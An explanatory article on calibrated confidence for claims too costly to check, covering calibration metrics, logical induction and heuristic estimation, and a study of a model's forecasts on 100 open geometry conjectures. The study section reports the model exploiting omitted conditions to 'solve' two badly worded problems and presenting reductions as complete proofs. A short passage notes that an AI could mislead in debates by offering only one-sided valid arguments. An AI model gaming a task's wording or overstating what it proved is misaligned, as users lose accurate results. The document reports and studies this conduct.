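# Calibrated confidence on claims too expensive for an AI to verify

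## What calibration means when a claim cannot be fully checked

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's confidence matches how often the forecaster is right. Statisticians developed the idea for weather forecasts, and it also applies to language models. Suppose a user uploads a 40-page proof and asks a model whether it is right, or asks whether a change across sixty files of a large codebase will work. With limited time and compute, the model can only read the whole thing once and check a few lemmas closely or run some of the tests. A probability is then more useful than a refusal, which would withhold what the model found, or a flat "yes", which would claim too much.

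Confidence here means the probability that a given claim is correct, as stated by a model or read from it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that calibration is a property of a population of claims. Among claims given confidence p, a share p should turn out correct. A single 80% forecast on a proof is therefore neither calibrated nor miscalibrated, because the proof either holds or doesn't, and one outcome cannot show whether 80% was the right number.

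### Ten forecasts worked by hand

Invent a model that has judged ten proofs, and suppose that experts later settled all ten.

| Stated confidence | Claims | Correct | Share correct | Error in the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 15 points too high |
| 70% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 20 points too high |
| 20% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 30 points too low |

The mean confidence is 68% and six of the ten proofs are correct, so the overconfidence gap (mean confidence minus the success rate) is 8 points. The gap is this small only because the two forecasts at 20% were too low and cancelled part of the excess elsewhere. Expected calibration error (ECE) ignores the direction of each band's error and weights its size by the band's share of the claims, which gives 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.20. But ECE depends on where the analyst draws the bands. If the 70% and 20% claims are pooled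 into one band, their errors nearly cancel and the ECE of the same ten forecasts drops to 0.08.

The Brier score needs no bands. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the proof is correct and 0 if it is not, and lower is better. A 90% forecast has a squared error of 0.01 if the proof is correct and 0.81 if it is not. Over the ten claims the squared errors add up to 2.68, for a score of 0.268. A forecaster who knows only the base rate, six in ten, and says 60% every time scores 0.24, which is better, and has an ECE of zero. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) use this kind of constant forecast in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* to show that perfect calibration can be worthless, because a forecast that is the same for every proof doesn't help anyone decide which proofs to trust.

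The constant forecast lacks discrimination, the ability to give correct claims higher confidence than incorrect ones. AUROC measures this ability. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as how often you would win a bet that, of one correct and one incorrect claim drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. Here there are 6 × 4 = 24 such pairs, and the bet wins on 11, ties on 8 and loses on 5. If ties count as half a win, the AUROC is 15/24, or 0.625. The constant forecast gets 0.5, the same as random guessing.

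The invented model's forecasts therefore carry some information about which proofs are sound, but they still score worse than a constant forecast of the base rate. A decomposition of the Brier score that Lin and colleagues take from the statistician Allan Murphy shows why: 0.268 = 0.240 + 0.043 − 0.015. The base rate alone accounts for 0.240, miscalibration adds 0.043, and discrimination subtracts 0.015. Relabelling the forecasts with the observed shares, 75% for the top band and 50% for the other two, would lower the score to 0.225, which beats the constant forecast. The AUROC would stay at 0.625, because relabelling adds no information about which proofs are sound.

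### Success, validity and truth

A confidence figure can refer to any of three events, and studies often conflate them. The first is that the model succeeds at the task, which for a theorem means producing a proof that a grader accepts. The second is that a particular proof or patch is valid. The third is that the statement itself is true, regardless of the arguments offered for it.

These probabilities can differ widely. A model that proves 30% of problems of some kind should assign about a 30% chance of success to a new one before starting. Once it has written a proof, the right probability that the proof is correct might be 5% or 90%. The probability that the statement itself is true is different again. A mathematical statement is already true or false, so this probability reflects limited knowledge and computation rather than chance.

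A formula from the study of catastrophic risk ties validity to truth. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a report which puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion gives that figure only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. With X for the conclusion and A for "the argument is sound", the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

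A valid proof guarantees its conclusion, so a theorem is always at least as likely to be true as its proof is to be valid. Suppose a model gives a proof a 40% chance of being valid, and thinks the theorem has a 70% chance of being true even if the proof fails. Its probability for the theorem is then 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.82. If the user asks whether the proof works and the model answers 82%, which is its confidence in the theorem, it overstates its confidence in the proof by 42 percentage points.

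*Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (Hales, 2013) describes incorrect proofs of correct statements as abundant. Four colours do suffice for any map, but Alfred Kempe's proof of this stood for over a decade before anyone found the flaw. *Isaac Newton as a Probabilist* (Stigler, 2006) gives another example. In 1693 Samuel Pepys asked Newton whether it was best to bet on at least one six from six dice, at least two from twelve, or at least three from eighteen. Newton correctly chose the six dice (the chances are about 0.665, 0.619 and 0.597) and supported the choice with a sound calculation, but he also gave a short logical argument that fails. The argument doesn't use the probability of rolling a six, so it would apply equally to loaded dice. Yet if each die had a one-in-four chance of landing on six, the twelve-dice bet would be better than the six-dice bet. None of the commentators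 Stigler consulted had noticed the error, and one reason he suggests is that Newton's numbers were right.

The same split occurs in software, where a model can correctly locate a bug and still write a bad fix, or write a fix that works for reasons other than the ones the model gives.

### What checking costs

Nobody would need a confidence figure for long if every claim were easy to check. Verification cost is the computation, money or expert time needed to establish whether a claim is correct.

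Computation is the simplest obstacle to checking a claim. By Hales's account, the 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem took about 1,200 hours on an IBM mainframe. The 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 2,000 hours, which later simplifications cut to about 20. Clement Lam's 1989 result, which rules out a finite geometry called the projective plane of order 10, took about 2,000 hours on a Cray supercomputer. Hales reported in 2013 that no one had independently verified it, and Lam declined to call it a proof.

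Expert time is harder to get. If a proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check every step, so checking the steps takes almost no expert time. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the informal question meant. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) measured how much a person still has to read for ten results that OpenAI released with Lean proofs in August 2026. The proofs came to 20.6 megabytes and the statements that a person needs to read to 55.6 kilobytes, but those statements contain 218 custom definitions, and few people can judge them. The paper's argument shows that a formal check cannot settle what an informal question means. It does not support the paper's stronger conclusion that no machine could do this reading even in principle, because a model can read a definition and give a fallible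 judgement of it, as an expert does.

The queue for expert attention is growing. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, drawn from about 4,000 problems it had given to a model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) call the release industrial pollution because there is a fixed supply of the human attention needed to turn a posted proof into accepted knowledge. One can accept their point about attention without calling the release pollution. Somebody has to decide which manuscripts to read first, and informative confidence figures help with that decision.

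Missing ground truth is the most awkward problem, because it also affects the measurement of calibration. All the metrics above need a confidence and a verdict on correctness for each claim, and claims that are too expensive to check have no verdict. Researchers therefore measure calibration on claims that somebody could check, which tend to be shorter and easier, and hope that the result applies to the rest. Verdicts can also be wrong. Ord and colleagues mention a search routine in Java's standard libraries whose bug came to light after nine years, and until then any study that used the routine would have marked it correct.

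### Two hundred steps

Long arguments are risky even when every step is reliable. If a proof has 200 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that it has no errors is 0.99^200, or about 13%. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 82%. Reaching 95% would require an error rate of about one step in 3,900. Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, trace this argument back to David Hume and note that at one error per thousand steps, a proof of more than seven hundred steps is more likely than not to have failed.

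Checking a small sample of steps is weak evidence that a whole proof is correct. Suppose the model checks 20 of the 200 steps, picked at random. If each step has a 99% chance of being correct, the model will find no errors 82% of the time. If each has a 99.9% chance, it will find none 98% of the time. A clean sample therefore hardly helps the model tell which kind of proof it has. Yet the chance that the whole proof is correct, given a clean sample, is about 16% for the first kind and 84% for the second.

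The simple product assumes that errors are independent, but real errors cluster. A misread definition spoils every step that uses it. Lin and colleagues give an example of two steps that both succeed if the same fair coin lands heads. Each step has a 50% chance, so the product is 25%, but the true chance that both succeed is 50%. If one step succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the product is still 25%, but the true chance is zero. Multiplication is exact only if each factor is the chance that a step holds given that all the earlier ones held. In the long proof, suppose the 200 steps form 20 blocks of ten, and within each block the steps are either all right or all wrong. Each step is still 99% reliable, but the chance of no error is now 0.99^20, or 82%, so the simple product of 13% is too pessimistic. Lin and colleagues conclude that if the product of a model's step confidences is far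 too high, clustered errors cannot be the whole explanation, and the step confidences are suspect.

An error also need not be fatal. Proofs are more like networks than chains, and Viteri and DeDeo point out that a result with two independent lines of support survives the loss of either. With a 1% chance of error at each step, a single chain of 20 steps fails 18% of the time, while two separate ten-step lines both fail less than 1% of the time. The gain disappears if both lines rest on the same bad lemma. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) cites the philosopher Jeremy Avigad for the view that mathematical methods work partly because they tolerate small errors. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is a famous example. William Thurston wrote in *On proof and progress in mathematics* that experts came to believe it from its main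 ideas, long before anyone could check the details. The proof did have a serious gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor closed.

Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) gives a rough count of how often repair is easy. In it, the mathematician Tim Gehrunger describes how the model GPT-6.1 Sol searched for counterexamples to the main theorems of 656 recent papers. About 30% of the papers had an error with a simple repair, and about 6% had a central claim that needed reworking. A search for counterexamples can catch only false statements, so it misses every broken proof of a true one. The count still shows how much the grading rule matters. A grader who fails a proof for any flaw will reach different verdicts from one who allows small repairs, so the same confidence figures can be calibrated under the lenient rule and overconfident under the strict one.

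Compounding errors also make it hard to show that length itself makes models overconfident. Suppose a model states 85% confidence in a proof of any length. If each step independently has a 99% chance of being correct, the chance that the whole proof is correct is 82% at 20 steps and 13% at 200, so the overconfidence gap grows from 3 percentage points to 72 even though the stated confidence stays the same. Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) favour a simple explanation in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*: difficulty lowers accuracy directly, but confidence follows accuracy only loosely, so the gap widens. To attribute overconfidence to length itself, a study would have to compare long and short tasks with the same success rate.

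### Where the number comes from, and when

The most direct way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model to state one. This works for any task, but the figure changes with the wording of the question.

A language model also assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that it writes, and the product of these is the probability of the whole text. *Confidence over Time* (Mao, Venkat and colleagues, 2026) explains that this product is a poor measure of confidence in long reasoning because it shrinks as the text grows, whether or not the text is right. For a thousand tokens at 99% each, the product is about 1 in 23,000. Averaging per token reduces the problem, but filler words then count as much as the key step in the argument. A variant is to ask the model whether its answer is true and use the probability it assigns to the token "true".

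A model can also estimate its confidence by answering the same question many times and taking the share of matching answers. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) notes that this agreement scores the question rather than any particular chain of reasoning, and that it takes roughly ten times the computation. This is a serious limit for proofs, because ten attempts may all conclude that the theorem is true while each contains a different gap. Asking different models does not remove the difficulty. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026), the mathematician Najib Idrissi describes asking two or three other models to find flaws in promising arguments, but does not treat their agreement as settling the matter, because their errors are not independent.

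The remaining source is the model's internal activations, from which researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict whether an answer is correct. Training a probe requires access to those activations and answers already known to be right or wrong, which brings back the problem of missing ground truth. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) warns against treating stated numbers, agreement and probes as interchangeable measures of one quantity, so a calibration result for one of them is weak evidence about the others.

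The timing of a confidence estimate matters as much as its source. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that a model can use different information depending on when it is asked. Before the work starts, the model knows only the task and what it understands of its own abilities, so it can estimate only its chance of success. Asking at this stage can save the most work, since a low estimate can be a reason to skip the attempt. During the work, the model can use an estimate at each checkpoint to decide whether to stop, back up or ask for help. Lin and colleagues want calibration measured separately at every checkpoint, because pooling them lets caution early in a run hide overconfidence late in it. They add that the population changes, as only the runs that last long enough reach the later checkpoints. After the work, the model can draw on the finished proof or patch and on any checks it was able to run,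 and only then can it estimate whether that particular piece of work is valid.

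## Probabilities for undecided mathematical statements

Standard probability theory describes a reasoner who has already worked out all of mathematics, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem using the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, so a perfect Bayesian (someone who follows the laws of probability exactly) must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, they must give it probability zero. But anyone who hasn't computed the digit would sensibly give the claim a probability of 10%. The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950.

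Uncertainty about an undecided mathematical statement is called logical uncertainty. Thinking alone can remove it, unlike uncertainty about how a hidden coin landed. The usual defence of the probability laws, the Dutch book argument, is that a bookmaker can take a sure profit from anyone whose odds break them. But the philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out that the bookmaker only needs to know a theorem that the bettor doesn't. By that standard, it would be irrational for mathematicians to be unsure about any problem they haven't solved.

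A model's 80% confidence in a proof it has only skimmed reflects logical uncertainty too. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) also treats an AI predictor's uncertainty about its own probabilities as logical uncertainty.

### A number near 10^100

A number N chosen at random near 10^100 is either prime or not. A computer can find out which in about a second, so N is only a stand-in for claims that nobody has the resources to settle.

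The prime number theorem says that about one in ln x of the numbers near x is prime. Here ln x is about 230, which gives a probability of 0.43%. Now suppose that N turns out not to be divisible by 2. Half of all numbers drop out and no large primes do, so the probability doubles. Ruling out 3, 5 and 7 multiplies it by 3/2, 5/4 and 7/6:

(1/230) × 2 × 3/2 × 5/4 × 7/6 ≈ 0.019, or 1.9%.

A randomized test can then provide more evidence. The best-known one, the Miller–Rabin test, picks a random number below N and checks a condition that every prime satisfies. A composite number passes for at most a quarter of the possible picks, so each pass multiplies the odds that N is prime by at least four. The odds start at about 1 to 52, so after five passes they are at least 1,024 to 52, or roughly 20 to 1, which is a probability of 95%.

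| Checks so far | Probability that N is prime |
|---|---|
| Size only | 0.43% |
| Not divisible by 2 | 0.87% |
| Nor by 3 | 1.3% |
| Nor by 5 | 1.6% |
| Nor by 7 | 1.9% |
| One pass of the test | at least 7% |
| Two passes | at least 24% |
| Three passes | at least 55% |
| Four passes | at least 83% |
| Five passes | at least 95% |

Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100,000 numbers like N, about 1,900 are prime, and all of these pass the test five times. At most about 96 of the 98,100 composites do too. So at most about 1,996 numbers pass, and about 1,900 of them are prime, which means a forecaster who says 95% for each will not be overconfident on average.

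This method works because the error rate has a known limit and the checks are independent. The limit of one quarter is a theorem about every composite number. If composites could pass half the time, five passes would guarantee only a 38% probability that the number is prime. The checks are independent because each run makes a fresh random pick. Five runs with the same pick amount to one check and would leave the probability at 7%. A model that reads a long proof five times has neither advantage. There is no known theorem about how often it accepts a flawed proof, and if the model misses a gap once, it may well miss it again.

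### Logical induction

For most mathematical claims, a reasoner has no error rate from which to calculate a probability. Garrabrant and colleagues proposed logical induction as a standard for good probabilities that applies even without one. It keeps the Dutch book idea but limits the bookmaker's computing power.

"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 1.9 cents for "N is prime" means a probability of 1.9%. Every day a slow deductive process, such as a program that lists theorems, adds to the set of proved statements, and the reasoner posts new prices. The traders are programs that read the price history and place orders. Their computing time can grow only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the day number.

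A market meets the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit, counting every world that the deductive process has not yet ruled out. If the market priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy a share a day and make 50 cents on each once the deductive process proved the statement. A trader can also profit from inconsistent prices without understanding the statements. If A and not-A each cost 30 cents, it can buy both for 60 cents and collect a dollar whichever is true.

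Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet the criterion, by a construction with two parts:

- One routine lists all polynomial-time traders. On day n it takes the first n, caps the losses of each with a budget, and merges them into one combined trader, with smaller weights for traders further down the list.
- Another routine searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2^−n dollars that day, whatever turns out to be true.

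Such prices exist because the rules require orders to vary continuously with prices. A trader that buys at a low price and sells at a high one must neither buy nor sell at some price in between, and a fixed-point theorem extends this to many statements at once. The combined trader's total gain stays below a dollar, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never exceeds 1. No single trader can exploit the market, because the combined trader holds a fixed fraction of each trader's budgeted positions and would then exploit it too.

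The criterion implies that prices converge, because a price that swung between 40 and 60 cents forever would let a trader keep buying low and selling high. It also implies that the prices obey the laws of probability in the limit, where the price of "N is prime" is $0 or $1. If an efficient program lists theorems that take longer and longer to prove, the price of the nth theorem on day n still approaches $1 as n grows, however late its proof arrives. The paper compares this to G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them. When the truth of similar statements looks random to every efficient trader, prices settle at the observed frequency, such as 10 cents for the claim that a distant digit of π is a 7.

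The calibration guarantee applies to series of statements that an efficient program can write out and that can each be proved or disproved. Among the statements assigned a probability near 80% when they came up, the share that are true either converges to a value near 80% or keeps returning to near 80% without converging.

Calibration can look terrible in that second case. The paper describes clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more statements, where the statements in each cluster are all true or all false, depending on whether some remote digit of π is even. A probability of 50% is right for each statement. But the tenth cluster has a billion members, and if they are all true, at least 90% of the statements so far are true. Claims about a codebase that all rest on one library function could behave the same way. The guarantee is stronger if an efficient program can work out how earlier cases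 ended before the next forecast is due. The average difference between probability and truth value then goes to zero.

The algorithm is not usable in practice. It searches for prices by trying one list of rational numbers after another, and no program can compute in general how long convergence will take. Suppose a program could name, for every statement and every margin, a day by which the price must be within that margin of $1 if the statement is a theorem. Every statement that isn't a theorem would eventually miss a deadline, and a search for proofs would find every statement that is. Together, these two checks would decide what is provable, which no program can do. The algorithm also can't concentrate on a particular question, as a user with one proof to judge would need it to. Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors are not for practical use, and compare them to Ray Solomonoff's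 ideal method of prediction, which is uncomputable but resembles many practical methods that combine the advice of several experts.

### Heuristic estimation

A logical inductor gives more weight to a style of argument as that style succeeds, but has no built-in way to weigh an argument on its merits. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) try to describe a program that does, which they call a heuristic estimator. It takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess based on them. Unlike a proof checker, which needs a complete proof, the estimator gives a number from the start and revises it as arguments arrive, much as the divisibility checks raised the estimate for N from 0.43% to 1.9%.

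The method relies mainly on the presumption of independence. If nothing suggests a link between A and B, it estimates the chance of both as the product of their separate chances, and revises the estimate if someone finds a link. For example, a random N near 10^100 has about a 1 in 230 chance of being prime, so the first estimate of the chance that N and N + 2 are both prime is 1/230², or about 1 in 53,000. But if N is odd, so is N + 2, which makes N + 2 more likely to be prime. This and the other known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%, to 1 in 40,000. The first estimate for N and N + 1 is also 1 in 53,000, but it falls to zero once someone notices that one of the two must be even.

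According to the paper, an estimator's probability covers chance, such as an unlucky run of composites, but not the possibility that someone will find a new consideration that overturns the estimate. Even a heuristic probability of 1 can therefore be wrong.

Fermat's Last Theorem illustrates both mild and drastic revisions to a probability estimate. The theorem says that a^n + b^n = c^n has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Eric Neyman, 2024) notes that Paul Erdős and Stanislaw Ulam gave a heuristic argument for it in 1971, more than twenty years before Wiles's proof. For n = 4, Christiano and colleagues start by treating "is a sum of two fourth powers" and "is a fourth power" as unrelated properties. Their estimate of the probability that a solution exists then changes as follows.

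| Argument | Chance of a solution for n = 4 |
|---|---|
| Presumption of independence alone | 2.8% |
| No solution has a = 6 as the larger number on the left | 2.3% |
| Multiples of a solution are solutions too, so count only those without a common factor | 1.4% |
| Both kinds of number are denser at the low end of the range | 1.7% |
| Fourth powers leave only remainders 0 and 1 when divided by 5 | 2.2% |

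Checking a modest number of further cases lowers the estimate to about 0.01%. The correct value is zero, so two steps in the table moved the estimate away from it, although both were sound.

For n = 3, the method at first failed badly, assigning probability 1 to the existence of a solution. A formula turns any solution into a larger one, and careful analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way. Since there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimate drops to 0. The paper describes such a large change as unusual. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions, while the heuristic predicts infinitely many, spread very thinly. Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988.

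Valid arguments can happen to favor a false conclusion, so someone can mislead deliberately by presenting only those that do. Suppose N is the product of two fifty-digit primes, but the listener doesn't know this. Learning that a small prime doesn't divide N is a sound reason to raise the probability that N is prime, and an advocate could supply a great many such reasons. The same danger arises in debates between AI systems that attach probabilities to parts of an argument.

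Later work asks what a good revision looks like. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, propose that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π. If Π′ is a smaller set contained in Π, they want

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

The best guess about a later estimate is the present estimate. Before anyone checks whether N is even, the probability that it is prime is 0.43%. The check is equally likely to reduce this to zero or raise it to 0.87%, and the average of those is 0.43%. The paper's example adds up the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 to 120. With no digits computed, the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. The first digit is a 5, so the estimate rises to 90.5. The second is a 4, so it returns to 90. Once all twenty digits are computed,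 the sum is 78, well below the first estimate, though nobody could have predicted the direction of the change beforehand.

Under this rule, a model that expects its confidence in a proof to fall after it checks the hardest lemma should lower that confidence now. Anyone can test whether a model follows the rule, without knowing which proofs are right, by recording its confidence before and after the check on many proofs and seeing whether the average change is near zero. Passing shows only that the model's confidence doesn't shift in a predictable direction. It could still be too high both before and after the check.

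An estimator could also satisfy the equation trivially, by treating questions about its own output as a special case. Christiano and colleagues therefore also consider errors over a distribution of problems. The simplest condition is an average error of zero, which for yes-or-no claims means an overconfidence gap of zero. Stronger conditions require errors to be uncorrelated with chosen predictors, which can take a great deal of computation. For the expected product of several correlated normal variables, they prove that computing an accurate linear estimator is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a general logic puzzle. Approximate accuracy takes less computation, but they show this only under certain assumptions about the predictors.

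### Objections to both theories

A logical inductor's guarantees are about the limit, so they don't constrain its probabilities on any particular day. It would still be a logical inductor if its probabilities for the first million days were replaced with nonsense, so a user can't use the theory to judge whether 80% is a good probability for a proof today. The defence is that the criterion is a standard for measuring other methods, like Solomonoff's, and that no logical inductor could have computable convergence rates.

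We can still test a forecaster in finite time by looking for easily computed bets that exploit it. Suppose a model gives a theorem a 60% probability and its own proof of the theorem 70%. For 70 cents, a bettor can sell the model a contract that pays $1 if the proof is valid, and for 60 cents, buy one that pays $1 if the theorem is true. The bettor gains at least 10 cents whatever the truth is, because a valid proof makes the theorem true. Such bets expose inconsistent probabilities, but to detect a model that is consistent and overconfident, someone has to settle some of the claims.

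Another objection is that the starting probability depends on the reference class, the group of cases that supplies the base rate. The 1.9% figure comes from treating N as a random number with no small factors. Using size alone would give 0.43%, and five passes would then guarantee a probability of only 82%. If N came from an encryption key built by multiplying two large primes, the right starting probability would be zero. Proofs are harder to classify because a given proof belongs to several groups, such as proofs by the same model, proofs of the same length and proofs of famous conjectures, and the success rates in those groups may differ widely.

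Heuristic estimation treats the origin of N as one more argument to weigh with the rest. Strong checks also make the starting probability matter less. After ten passes, a starting probability of 0.43% rises to at least 99.98%, and one of 1.9% rises to at least 99.995%. Logical induction doesn't require choosing a single class, because in the long run its prices show no persistent bias on any subseries that an efficient program can pick out, provided the share of true statements in that subseries converges. But this guarantee holds only in the limit. For a single hard proof, with no check whose error rate is known, the probability still depends heavily on the choice of class.

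Researchers also have not settled which consistency rules a limited reasoner should obey. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a heuristic estimator should have, including giving the right value for constants, adding up correctly, respecting proofs, and ignoring repeated or irrelevant arguments. They knew of no estimator with all six, and their best attempt often produced "probabilities" below 0 or above 1. Informal heuristic arguments, however, are widely available. After sampling Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory, they judged that they could find a convincing one for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking this figure too seriously, and it measures how often such arguments are available rather than how often they are right.

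For probabilities over all of arithmetic, some of the conflicts are provable. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) examine a 1982 framework by Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir in which a statement of pure arithmetic has probability 1 exactly when it is true. A formula that defined these probabilities would therefore define arithmetical truth, and Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can do that. Because the probabilities can't be defined in the language of arithmetic, no program can compute them. Mercier and colleagues then build a weaker framework, based on provability instead of truth, in which the probabilities are definable but still not computable.

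Logical induction avoids this result because its prices are fully consistent only in the limit. Each day's prices are computable but somewhat inconsistent. Logical induction also fails Gaifman's condition that a reasoner who has seen every instance of a general law should become certain of the law. If a law about the numbers has no proof, its price will stay below $1 forever, even if the law is confirmed for 1, 2, 3 and every later number. This is a small loss for someone judging a 40-page proof. The inconsistency at finite times is more serious, because the theory doesn't limit how large it may be on the day the user needs an answer.

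## A model's forecasts on 100 open conjectures

Neither theory determines what probability a model should give an unsolved problem today, but researchers can collect a model's forecasts and compare them with what happens. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) did this for geometric analysis, the study of shapes through differential equations.

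The researchers tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. OpenAI says that in Ultra mode the model uses subagents to speed up complex work. On 12 August 2026 the model listed 100 open conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving in one or two focused sessions, then gave each a probability of success. The researchers had asked for 50 little-known problems and 50 of medium renown so that the model couldn't fill the list with easy obscure ones. One of the conjectures is, in effect, that the regular pentagon has the lowest fundamental tone of all five-sided drums with the same area. The model estimated that it had an 85% chance of settling this conjecture, but it did not succeed.

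From then until 1 September, the model worked on all 100 problems. It could search the literature, run symbolic and numerical computations, and use parallel copies of itself as researchers and reviewers.

### From 100 problems to 87

Eight of the 100 problems already had solutions when the model made its forecasts. The model had solved two itself while preparing the list. Mathematicians had published solutions to the other six, five of which the model had wrongly listed as open. One of the model's own solutions disproves a conjecture by Angenent, Daskalopoulos and Sesum that a certain weighted surface area, in which parts farther from the origin count for less, is below 2 for every convex body in any number of dimensions. For a nine-dimensional cube with sides of length 4.8, centred at the origin, this area is just over 2.

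The researchers dropped five of the remaining 92 problems because their wording was faulty. Three had no clear true-or-false answer. The model answered the other two, but only by exploiting conditions the researchers had left out. In one, it set a parameter to zero, which made the equation hold for every function.

The model solved nine of the remaining 87 problems. Other people settled three more after the forecasts, and those three count as failures for the model. The other 75 stayed open.

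A separate copy of the model checked the hypotheses, calculations and scope of each claimed solution. All nine solutions also have Lean proofs, and two other models compared the Lean statements with the original conjectures. Lean's mathematical library lacks much of geometric analysis, so some of the proofs assume known results. Khaitan and colleagues mention "a couple" of such cases in their abstract, but their appendix describes assumed results for eight of the nine. If any of these assumptions were wrong, the model would have solved fewer than nine problems and its forecasts would look worse.

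### Poor probabilities, some ability to rank

The model's mean forecast was 61.7%, or about 54 expected solutions. It found nine, a success rate of 10.3%, so it was overconfident by 51 percentage points.

| Forecast | Problems | Mean forecast | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
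| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% |

The forecasts are too high in every band, so no errors cancel and the ECE equals the gap, 0.513. The exclusions hardly affect this result. On the full list of 100, the model solved 13 conjectures, while its mean forecast was 62.4%.

The model's forecasts have a Brier score of 0.351. Forecasting 50% every time would have scored 0.25, because the squared error is then 0.25 whether or not the model solves the problem. Always forecasting the base rate of 10.3% would have scored 0.103 × 0.897, or about 0.09. The model's forecasts were worse than both, but 0.25 is the fairer comparison because nobody knew the base rate in August.

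Khaitan and colleagues found that the forecasts still carried some information about which problems the model would solve. The AUROC was 0.714, against 0.5 for guessing. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated 75% or higher (23.5%) and five of the other 70 (7.1%). A mathematician with time for only 17 problems would therefore have done better with the problems the model rated highest than with a random choice, which would have contained fewer than two of the nine solved problems on average. But these numbers are small, and 17 problems drawn at random would include four or more of the nine about 7% of the time.

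This ranking improves the Brier score only slightly. In Murphy's decomposition with the five bands above, the base rate accounts for about 0.093 of the score and miscalibration adds 0.267, while discrimination subtracts only 0.010. Replacing each forecast with the share solved in its band would lower the score to 0.083, slightly better than always stating the base rate. Even this overstates the improvement, because the correction uses the same outcomes it is tested on.

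The ranking also worked only for the little-known problems. Of the 46 that were open at the time of the forecasts, the model solved eight, and its forecasts had an AUROC of 0.730. It solved one of the 46 open problems of medium renown, and it had given that one a forecast of 50%, the lowest allowed. The five medium-renown problems that it rated 75% or higher all stayed open, four of them about pentagons and hexagons.

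### Mistaking a reduction for a proof

High forecasts often reflected a real insight into the problem's structure. According to Khaitan and colleagues, the model's recurring error was to treat a plausible reduction as a complete proof. A reduction shows that a conjecture would follow from another statement, which may look easier but still needs a proof.

The only 90% forecast among the 87 failed in this way. The task was to find the exact stability index of the Carlotto–Schulz hypertorus, a minimal hypersurface, which is the higher-dimensional counterpart of a soap film. The index counts the independent small deformations that reduce the surface's area. The model reduced the problem to a set of inequalities about differential equations, which had to hold uniformly, but could not prove them.

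The problem appears to match a June 2026 conjecture in Perdomo (2026), *The stability index and Yau's conjecture for Carlotto-Schulz minimal hypertori, part II*. Perdomo proposed an index of 27 for the first surface in the family and a formula for all the later ones, and confirmed both numerically up to the hundredth case. For the first surface, however, the proved result was only that the index is at least 15. Numerical evidence like this is a good reason to believe the formula, but a much weaker reason to expect that anyone can prove it in a few sessions. A forecaster who confuses the two questions will give a number that is far too high. The model may have done this, but that is a guess because the study doesn't include its reasons for the 90%.

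The model had given an 85% chance to a similar problem, which was to show that a surface called the critical hyperbolic catenoid has index four. It proved that the index is four if two explicit quantities have the right signs, and wrote this reduction in Lean, but it never proved that they do. In other cases a quantity had a clear sign in numerical tests but shrank to zero at the extremes of a parameter's range, so the tests could not be turned into a proof.

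### The model chose its own problems

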